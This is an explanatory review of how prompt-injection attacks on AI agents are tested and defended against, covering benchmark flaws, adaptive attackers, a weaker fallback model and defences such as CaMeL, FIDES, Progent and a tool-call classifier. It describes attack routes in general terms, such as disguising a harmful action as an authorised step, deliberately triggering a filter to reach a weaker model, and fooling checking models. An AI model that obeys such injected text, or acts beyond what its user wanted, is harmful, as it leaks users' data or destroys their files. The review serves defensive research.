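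Inaction can be harder to spot when it comes from the model itself. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but the agent had often put off payments whose details were unclear. The researchers then told the agent that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. Inaction probably doesn't explain all of Haiku's low attack success rates, since in Ma's tests it completed 70.2% of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack.

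Checkers both overcount and undercount successful attacks. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the set an agent had chosen, then counted their use as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its tools freely, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, so most of the apparent vulnerability had come from the test.

They also found cases in AgentDojo where the attack text had replaced the bill that the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could complete the task. One check required a colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message and then a second one failed. Correcting such faults in the benchmark raised GPT-4o's measured utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

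Some attackers' goals can also be met by chance. *LongPIBench* (2026) measures how often this happens by running each task without an attack. In its paper-review task, one model met the attacker's goal 3% of the time with no attack, so a rate of 4% under attack would be weak evidence that the attack had any effect. The choice of checker can also affect the result. *Render Before Reading* uses a strict measure that requires the right action with the right details, and a relaxed one that also counts failed attempts.

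Fixed attacks become less useful as tests as developers and models are exposed to them. Zhan and colleagues acknowledged that a developer could easily filter out the sentence they added to their attacks. In 2024 that sentence doubled the success rate against GPT-4. But when Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested GPT-4o, in a set-up that wasn't identical, the same sentence lowered the success rate from 8.3% to 3.8%, possibly because it made the attack more obvious.

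*ceLLMate* (2025) says that WASP's attacks are no longer a demanding test of defences, because developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection. The paper tests its browser defence with programs that carry out the attacker's goals directly, as if the agent had already fallen for the attack. This measures only whether the defence stops the action, not whether a model would obey the attacker. The security firm Gray Swan instead keeps most of its benchmark private.

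A new test can have the same problem if the people who write it also write the defence. Zhao and colleagues designed a defence for LivePI, with seven rules for its resources, and the attack success rate against GPT-5.3-Codex fell to 0%. They warn that this result doesn't show general protection.

An attack's average success rate can hide which tasks leave an agent most vulnerable. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how precisely the user had specified what to do. With no defence, the built-in attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini in 87.5% of cases where the user let the content the agent read determine its actions, for instance by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. For the two more precise kinds of task, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. A test made up mostly of precise requests would therefore make the same agent look safer.

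### What static tests are good for

Failing a static test is stronger evidence of vulnerability than passing one is of security. If an agent forwards its user's inbox in response to an attack published in 2024, an attacker could exploit that weakness with almost no effort. A developer can run the old attacks first and reserve the expensive testing for systems that pass.

Static tests are also repeatable. Ma and colleagues criticise them for overstating protection, but they note that the strongest attacks in the literature often involved a person, which makes them hard to reproduce or run at scale. With fixed attacks, two laboratories can try the same cases and look for the reason if their results differ. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found many of the faults in the checkers because they could rerun public tests and inspect individual cases.

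This makes static tests useful for catching regressions, which are failures an update causes in something that used to work. Suppose the developers of the inbox assistant add group chat and, like OpenClaw's developers, pass every message to the model under the user role. Rerunning fifteen old attacks would be enough to reveal the mistake before release. Running the same cases with harmless text instead of the attacks would show whether the update had made the assistant less useful.

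Keeping the attack fixed can also isolate a cause. Sakib and colleagues could attribute GPT-5.4's rise from 0% to 29.4% to where the text entered, because the wording was identical in both places. If an attacker had rewritten the text for each place, the new wording might have caused the difference.

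## Testing with attackers who adapt

Keeping an attack fixed helps a researcher find out what changed between two runs, but a real attacker has no reason to do so. If the inbox assistant ignores the stranger's first email, the stranger can try again by rewording it, moving the request into a calendar invitation or imitating a colleague's style. In a test with an adaptive attack, the attacker likewise revises the attack based on how the system responds.

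### The attack loop

Against the inbox assistant, an adaptive attack repeats three steps:

1. Propose: the attacker writes one or more candidate texts and puts each in an email.
2. Observe: the attacker runs the assistant and records the result. This may be only whether the calendar reached the stranger, or it may include the assistant's replies, tool calls and reasoning.
3. Revise: the attacker keeps whatever came closest to working and writes new candidates from it.

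The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the attacker runs out of attempts.

Let s(x) be the chance that text *x* succeeds against a particular system. A static test with *n* texts reports their average:

(s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)) / n

An adaptive attacker instead looks for the largest s(x) among all the texts they can reach within their budget. Suppose a defence always stops 99 of 100 known texts and never stops the other one. The static test gives an attack success rate of 1%, but an attacker who finds the text that works can use it every time.

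A program can run the loop as a search, in which a language model writes variations, another program scores them, and the best go on to the next round. An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradient descent to calculate which changes to the text would make the wanted output more likely. A model can also be trained to attack through reinforcement learning. It receives a reward when an attack works, so what it learns in one scenario can help it in the next. OpenAI trained its attacker for the Atlas browser this way. People are slower than any of these programs, but they can work out why an attack failed and try a completely different kind.

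### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used all four methods against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some defences reworded or marked the prompt. Others, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, trained the model, and others, such as PIGuard, were filters. The rest relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about, such as asking the model to repeat a secret phrase, which it would fail to do if an injection had diverted it.

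Attack success rates for most of these defences were originally reported as near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of them. They also ran a competition with a $20,000 prize fund and about 500 participants, who found ways past all the defences they attacked.

The title means that a developer has to choose and release a defence first, and the attacker can then study it. The original tests had mostly used attacks that existed before the defence, or weak automated attacks that took no account of how the defence worked. A filter trained on known injections may block all of them but still let through a new wording that the agent obeys.

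Nasr and colleagues showed that the original near-zero attack success rates were poor evidence of how the defences would perform against a determined attacker, the kind they were meant to stop. Their attackers knew the defences well and had a lot of computing power, so the results don't imply that 90% of attacks emailed by strangers would succeed.

### From a competition to a benchmark

The security firm Gray Swan regularly invites the public to attack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on one large competition of this kind. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI safety. Participants wrote indirect prompt injections against leading models, so people carried out the loop of proposing attacks, observing the results and revising.

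Gray Swan then turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the firm removed duplicates and selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models. They cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, where an agent looks at a screen and operates a mouse and keyboard. The attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment.

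The table gives the probability that an attacker has succeeded at least once after a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's result is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

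People developed the benchmark's 1,804 attacks adaptively, but the test itself is static, so nobody revised the attacks after seeing how Fable 5.1 responded. Models that were targets in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark because many of the attacks were made for them, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining models all face attacks designed for other models.

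The comparison between companies is also complicated by how Gray Swan ran the tests. It tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such protections. Any such protections would favour the competitors, so they can't explain Claude's lead.

Other developers have published less about what happens when an attacker keeps trying. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no such figures. In an outside test of the model by the company Promptfoo, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when attacks extended over several turns. That is a different type of attack, and GPT-5.2 is no longer current.

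A benchmark can change between reports while keeping the same name. In July 2026, The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%, but in September it was 4.8%. Anthropic's September report added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and it was the first to include answers from the older models that take over when a safety filter blocks the newer one. Either change could have raised the rate without Opus 5 becoming easier to attack. Comparing the July figure of 2.0% for Opus 5 with 1.0% for Fable 5.1 would therefore understate the improvement on the September test.

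On 9 November, Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as an upgrade. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and says it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Attempts and scenarios

When an attacker can try repeatedly, the attempt-level success rate is the share of all attempts that work, and the scenario-level success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and 20 of the 1,000 succeed, the attempt-level rate is 2%. The scenario-level rate is 100% if each scenario has two successes, and 10% if all 20 are in one scenario.

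If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an older result, repeated attempts succeeded less often than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. With *p* at 4.7%, the formula predicts a success rate of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rates were 33.6% and 63%. The first ten attempts helped the attacker nearly as much as independent attempts would have, but the next 90 helped much less, probably because the attacker had already succeeded in most of the easy scenarios and was mainly repeating attempts in the hard ones.

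The same thing happened in a test with Shade, a program Gray Swan built to attack agents. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. In one version of the test, it made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, 2.68% of the 8,000 attempts succeeded.

If each of the 200 attempts per scenario had an independent 2.68% chance of success, Shade would have a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in a given scenario, and would be expected to succeed in 39 or all 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 27, with an average of about eight successes in each, and had none in the other 13. The weakness was concentrated in certain scenarios, though not in just a handful.

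A scenario may be unsafe even if 200 attacks on it fail. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per attempt, at 95% confidence. Attempts by one program probably aren't independent, because it may keep trying variations on an idea that doesn't work. A person with a different idea might succeed at once.

Developers need both rates. The scenario-level rate shows how many tasks have a weakness that a patient attacker could find, and the attempt-level rate shows how many attempts the attacker is likely to need.

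### The same models and a stronger attacker

Gray Swan later trained a new version of Shade for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. Anthropic reports results for both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts for each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models reasoned before acting. Anthropic's probes add protection by checking tool results for signs of an injection before the model acts on them.

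| Model | Older Shade, no probes | Older Shade, with probes | Newer Shade, no probes | Newer Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

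Changing only the attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 without probes from 2.68% to 90.93%. Of the four models, Opus 5 was the second most resistant to the older Shade and the least resistant to the newer one. A company choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 for coding would have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests.

The probes helped most models a good deal. For Opus 5, they cut the newer attacker's share of successful attempts by four-fifths. This slowed attacks, but Shade still succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in all 40 scenarios. At a success rate of 18.21% per attempt, an attacker would need five or six attempts on average to succeed.

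Sonnet 5 benefited much less, as its rate fell from 19.47% to 15.76%. This is possibly because the model already ignored the more obvious injections, so the remaining attacks were also hard for the probes to recognise, but the figures don't test this explanation. Anthropic gives no utility figures beside these rates, so they don't show how often the probes interrupt legitimate work.

The attacker had two large advantages in these tests. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios it used for the evaluation, and Shade could make 200 attempts in each. Anthropic calls the conditions highly permissive and regards the tests as stress tests rather than estimates of the real threat.

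The test could have been harder, though, because Gray Swan trained the attacker, Shade, against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the newest ones. Shade had learned the scenarios well, but its training did not cover the weaknesses of Fable 5.1. The test was only partly adaptive by the standard of Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks for each defence. A version of Shade trained against Fable 5.1 might do better.

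### An older model behind the newer one

Many of the answers in the Fable 5.1 tests came from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers when Fable 5.1's filter against hacking blocks a request. The scores include these answers because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave such filters on.

This fallback accounts for Fable 5.1's high attack success rates in the coding test. With the older Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. None succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the newer Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks were on those requests. The overall success rate was 56.87%, so roughly nine in ten of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 worked.

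The same fallback did no visible harm on the Gray Swan benchmark, where about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs also switched to Opus 4.8. Among all the runs that used a fallback model, one attack in 1,653 succeeded (0.06%). The three rates range from 0.06% to about 89%, mostly for the same older model, but the tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Someone who saw only the benchmark would have concluded that the switch was safe.

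None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered in the newer test led to a successful attack. This doesn't show that the model itself is almost immune, because the filter determined which requests it answered. The attacks that looked most like hacking went to Opus 4.8, and these may have been the most effective ones. Opus 4.8 is also closer to the models on which Gray Swan trained Shade, and may have been one of them. Fable 5.1's result is still impressive, because the newer Shade did succeed directly against both Opus 5 and Fable 5, which also had filters.

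The distinction between the two models matters little to a user, who relies on the whole system. If the stranger's text reaches Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 follows it, the user's files are gone. An attacker who knew about the switch might deliberately trigger the hacking filter to get an answer from the weaker model. Anthropic built the filter to stop users from misusing Fable 5.1, but in this test it gave outsiders an easier target. The company says it is working on how its filters interact.

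### A mislabelled setting

Gray Swan found a mistake in the evaluations for Anthropic's earlier system cards. It had labelled some runs of the Claude 5 models "without thinking", meaning that the model acted without first reasoning through the situation. But the models were reasoning in those runs, because a change in the default settings had turned on adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason, and the testers had not switched it off.

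The September card uses the correct settings, which make a considerable difference in some tests. In computer use, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.18% of attempts when the model reasoned and 3.57% when it didn't. With the newer Shade in coding, the rates for Sonnet 5 were 19.47% with reasoning and 40.30% without it. Readers who relied on the earlier "without thinking" scores when deploying a model in that mode could have expected much more protection than it offered.

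Reasoning doesn't always help a model resist attacks. The newer Shade succeeded slightly more often against Opus 5 with reasoning on (90.93%) than with it off (84.94%). Fable 5.1 has no setting to turn reasoning off.

### Coding, computer use and browsing

The tests cover three kinds of work. These are the results for Fable 5.1 with the fallback included:

| Work | Attacker | Attempts | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | With added protections |
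|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Newer Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%, in 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | Shade | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%, in 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | Attacks written against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%, in 0 of 110 |

A developer can't tell from these results which kind of work is riskier, because each test has its own scenarios and its own attacker, and the attacker for coding had more training than the others. Coding looks by far the most dangerous and computer use the safest, but Fable 5.1 showed the opposite pattern on the Gray Swan benchmark, where the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

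Results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, also differed between tests. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in both coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in computer use.

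The computer-use figures for Fable 5.1 are also based on very few successful attacks. Two of 2,800 attempts worked, one of them through the fallback model. Five worked against Opus 5 with reasoning, all in a single scenario. Anthropic says chance could explain the difference between the two models. The probes did not change either model's rate, but they lowered the rate for Sonnet 5 from 2.25% to 1.46% with reasoning and from 4.86% to 1.04% without it.

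For browsing, Anthropic used 110 environments that it had kept out of training. It chose ones where the model would always encounter the attack, so that an agent couldn't score well by never reading the hostile text. A program then checked whether the injection had worked.

The browsing attacks succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts. The session switched to an older fallback model in about 16% of attempts, or roughly 176, and 21 of the successes came from these. The success rate was about 12% when an older model took over and about 1% when the session stayed on Fable 5.1. As in coding, the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. The attacks succeeded in only ten of the 110 scenarios, while ten independent attempts per scenario at the overall rate of 2.64% would produce at least one success in about 26.

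The last column for browsing shows results with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of protections, which combines the probes with a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call before it runs. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one succeeded against Fable 5, after a switch to Opus 4.8. This is a good result, and people actually use this configuration, whereas the browsing product never runs without the probes.

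However, the people who wrote these attacks had tested them against Opus 4.7 and did not revise them against auto mode. The test therefore shows that auto mode stops strong attacks that weren't designed to get past it. Nasr and colleagues found many defences that could do this, and most of them failed against attacks designed to beat them. Auto mode may well do better, since an attack has to get past two different checks, but the browsing test can't show whether it does.

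### How real attackers differ from test attackers

Anthropic gives two reasons why its coding test exaggerates the danger. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target is set up, and each attempt makes somebody more likely to notice them. Both are true of the stranger who writes to the inbox assistant. The stranger doesn't know what the user will ask, which other emails are in the inbox or which protections are running.

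Not knowing the target is only a partial obstacle, because anyone can pay for access to the same model and practise on an imitation of the assistant. The researchers who planted false memories in OpenClaw by email did this. Attacks also carry over from one model to the next. Some of the browsing attacks written against Opus 4.7 still worked on newer models, and the newer Shade, which Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models, succeeded directly against Opus 5 and Fable 5.

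The chance of being noticed can matter a great deal, depending on the attempt-level success rate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure gets the attacker blocked with probability *d*. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If *d* is 5%, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time when *p* is 12.80%, the rate for Fable 5.1 against the newer Shade with probes on. When *p* is 0.07%, the rate for computer use, the attacker succeeds 1.4% of the time. If *d* rises to 50%, these figures fall to 23% and 0.14%. The formula uses the same success rate for every attempt, so it overstates the attacker's chances in harder scenarios and understates them in easier ones. It still shows why cutting the attempt-level rate is valuable when failed attacks have consequences, even if the scenario-level rate barely moves.

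An attacker who doesn't care which user they reach can try many people once each instead of trying one person repeatedly. As Anthropic points out, someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If an email had a 0.07% chance of compromising each of 10,000 assistants, it would compromise seven on average, and each user would receive only one suspicious email. The actual number could be far from seven, because assistants that run on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs.

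No single user could detect an attack like this from one email, but the company that runs the model handles all 10,000 attempts. If the company logged the failed attempts, it could notice that the same text kept appearing and block it. It can't build that log from the model's replies alone, because models often ignore an injection without mentioning it.

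## Limiting what untrusted input can cause

No training method so far guarantees that a model will ignore instructions in the stranger's email, so the developers of the inbox assistant have to plan for cases where it obeys them. They can add checks around the model, which catch many attacks but are sometimes wrong. They can also use ordinary software to restrict what the assistant can do, whatever it has read. Restrictions give firmer guarantees but also prevent some of the work the user wants done.

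### Checks before and after the model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode's two checks, the probe on tool results and the classifier on actions. If the probe finds signs of an injection, it leaves the text in place but adds a warning to the model to distrust the content and go back to what the user asked for. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the user's project skip the classifier.

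The classifier is also a language model, so hostile text could mislead it. Anthropic therefore gives it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the tool results and the agent's explanations. If a web page causes the agent to try to post the user's passwords to an outside address, the classifier's input includes the attempt but no request for it from the user. However, this input doesn't always show where a detail came from. When an agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search result or made it up.

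The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4%. But the system now stops an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can only add misses. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user.

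The probe and the classifier combine differently, because an attack has to get past both:

P(both miss) = P(probe misses) × P(classifier misses | probe missed)

Suppose a probe and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. But the attacks that get past the probe may be the subtle ones, and if the classifier misses 60% of those, 6% of all attacks get past both. In the worst case, both miss the same attacks, so using them together still lets 10% through.

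Hiding tool results from the classifier keeps the text that fooled the agent from reaching the second check, which makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. The stranger's claim that every invitation needs a scheduling address reads like office procedure, so the probe may let it through, and adding a guest to an invitation is hardly alarming. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a similar attack in which every step looked reasonable. It worked in three of five runs, after auto mode had scored 0% in an outside test.

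Attackers can also target the checking model. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack to exploit the errors of models that check other models. Against some defences, it succeeded nearly five times as often as the standard attack.

### Passing on only the expected data

A system can let through only the data a task needs instead of looking for bad text. In a method that Yu and colleagues published in January 2026, a model specifies before each tool call what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. It then extracts only that data from the result.

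Longer text, such as the body of an email, goes through another test. A model reads the text, and the system checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model receives the text again, along with the tool's name, and removes the words that prompted the call. In tests with three open models, combining both methods brought the average success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks below 1%, with moderate utility.

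The tool-call test would probably cause trouble for the inbox assistant. The colleague's email asks for a meeting, which is a good reason to call the calendar tool, so the system might delete the sentence the user wants the assistant to act on. The format test would let the stranger's address through, because it is a valid email address. In both cases a language model does the extracting, so the hostile text could still mislead that model.

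### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, accepts that hostile text will mislead the model that reads it and makes sure that this model can't act. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together. Suppose the user of the inbox assistant names the colleague in the request:

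1. Plan: the first model sees the request but none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the unread emails, has them summarised, finds the time the colleague suggests, checks the calendar and creates an event with the colleague as the only guest.
2. Read: an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. When it needs to know the suggested time, it gives the email to a second model that has no tools. That model returns a time, which the interpreter stores in a variable. The first model never reads the email.
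3. Label: the interpreter attaches two facts to every value, namely where it came from and who may read it.
4. Check: before each tool call, a policy looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

The stranger's rule about scheduling addresses can no longer take effect. It may confuse the second model, but that model can only fill in the blanks it receives, and the plan has no blank for extra guests.

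The attacker has a better chance if the plan takes an address from an email, as in an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). The injected text can't change the subject or body of the outgoing message, because the plan fixed both in advance. It could change the recipient, but the address came from an untrusted email and stays labeled as untrusted until the policy check, where the system can refuse to send the message.

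### The rule for combining labels

Labels would be useless if a value lost them whenever a model summarised or rewrote it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a rule that prevents this. If a value *z* comes from inputs *x₁* to *xₙ*, then

origin(z) = untrusted if any origin(xᵢ) is untrusted, and trusted otherwise

readers(z) = readers(x₁) ∩ readers(x₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

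One untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. Two policies use these labels:

- The system takes a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
- It sends a value *a* only if recipients ⊆ readers(a), meaning that everyone who would receive it may read it.

Suppose only the user and a colleague may read the colleague's email, and only the user and a stranger may read the stranger's. Then only the user may read a summary of both. An instruction to forward the summary to the stranger therefore fails, however persuasive it is. A sincere request from the user to send it to the colleague also fails, unless the policy makes an exception.

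A developer can relax the first policy by requiring only the choice of tool and the recipient to come from trusted input, and letting the body of a message contain untrusted text. The assistant could then send the colleague a summary of a web page, but the page's text couldn't determine who receives it.

Labels follow data, so they don't cover information that leaks through the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant fetches a web page only when an email mentions a redundancy, whoever runs that page learns about the redundancy from the visit, even though the assistant sent them nothing from the email. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in CaMeL. Costa and colleagues also exclude such leaks from their guarantee, because preventing them would require blocking nearly every outgoing call after the agent had read anything private.

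CaMeL somewhat reduces utility and requires much more computation. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than simple filters because it has to write a program, sometimes rewrite it after an error, and call the second model for each piece of untrusted text. CaMeL also checks each tool call only just before making it, so a long plan can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before the first tool runs, but it may reject some safe plans that contain loops.

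### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses the same kind of labels but doesn't need a complete plan at the start, so the agent can work step by step as usual. When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, or have a second model, which has no tools, process the contents.

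This lets the assistant do a task that a fixed plan handles badly. If the user asks it to check the latest emails and create an event if anyone has requested a meeting, the next step depends on what the emails contain. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. The main model reads the answer and decides whether to continue, while the meeting details stay in a variable. A hostile email can still change the answer from no to yes, but it can't dictate a new task through a yes-or-no answer.

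On AgentDojo, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 injected tasks. With FIDES and its policy checks, no attack that broke a policy succeeded. However, the labels were easier to get right than they would be in practice, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but someone deploying such a system has to label the data without knowing where attacks will appear.

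The utility figures below are for tasks with no attack. The last column shows how many tasks require the agent to see some data before it can choose its next step.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Tasks that depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
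| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. The comparison with an unchecked agent matters more to someone deciding whether to adopt it. Average task completion across the four environments falls from 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES. Some of that loss came from GPT-4o's clumsy handling of variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

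### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a list of permissions between the agent and its tools without changing the agent's design. Each permission is a rule about a tool and its arguments. For the inbox assistant, the rules might allow it to read unread emails, read the calendar, and create an event whose guest is the colleague. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request alone, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. Hostile text could mislead this model as well, so another program compares the old rules, P, with the proposed ones, P′. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

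A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the rules needs no approval if the new rules permit nothing that the old ones didn't. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the user has chosen. On AgentDojo, only 6% of proposed changes needed approval.

Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o and kept utility about the same. In this test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Automatic approval disables Progent's guarantee, so the 1.0% mostly shows that GPT-4o wrote sensible rules even after reading AgentDojo's attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies the model's rule-writing as the weak point, since hostile tool results may lead the model to loosen its own restrictions.

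The operating system can enforce permissions too. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) ran an agent on GPT-4o mini in a compartment where the kernel, the core of the operating system, controlled which functions the agent could call. Fewer attacks succeeded under these restrictions. The model received the same list of functions whatever its permissions, so the drop came from the kernel, not a change in the prompt.

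### An adaptive attack on Progent

Twelve earlier defences looked strong against fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks for them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have also tested systems like CaMeL, FIDES and Progent mostly on fixed attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty's team tried an adaptive attack on Progent. Their text described the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping that the model writing Progent's rules would add permission for it.

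| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one handwritten attack design and didn't use an automated search to improve it. They also didn't try an attack that stays within the agent's existing permissions, which would be the natural way to get around a system like this.

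The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also wrote Progent's rules. In the office tasks it ignored the injections even with no defence, so that environment provides no evidence about Progent. The defence also had larger drawbacks than in the original tests. Under attack, it reduced the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many language model calls per task. Progent evidently needs a good model to write good rules.

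### What gets past these systems

The stranger may lie instead of giving instructions. If the stranger forges an email saying that the colleague can only meet on Friday, CaMeL's second model will return Friday, in the correct format and in the field meant for a time. A policy that rejected every untrusted time would stop this, but it would also reject the colleague's real suggestion. Costa and colleagues note that the stranger could also write an email instructing the second model to produce an empty summary, which the assistant would deliver without breaking any rule.

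Harm can also come from actions the user has permitted. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product among several valid ones, because the user asked it to buy a product. Sandboxes, which confine a program to certain resources, have a similar limitation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an attacker can still send out private data in a plausible message. More specific rules about recipients help, but Ji and colleagues found that several defences control tools and their arguments too loosely. An attack disguised to exploit this succeeded up to four times as often as the standard attack.

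An agent can't plan some tasks until it has read untrusted text. In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user asks the agent to do whatever is in Alice's email of weekly to-dos, so the agent has to decide which of the email's instructions to follow. FIDES can limit the agent to a small set of permitted actions and use the email to select among them, but a set large enough for every sort of to-do list would let a forged list trigger the same actions. Narisetty and colleagues regard this as the deepest open problem in the field.

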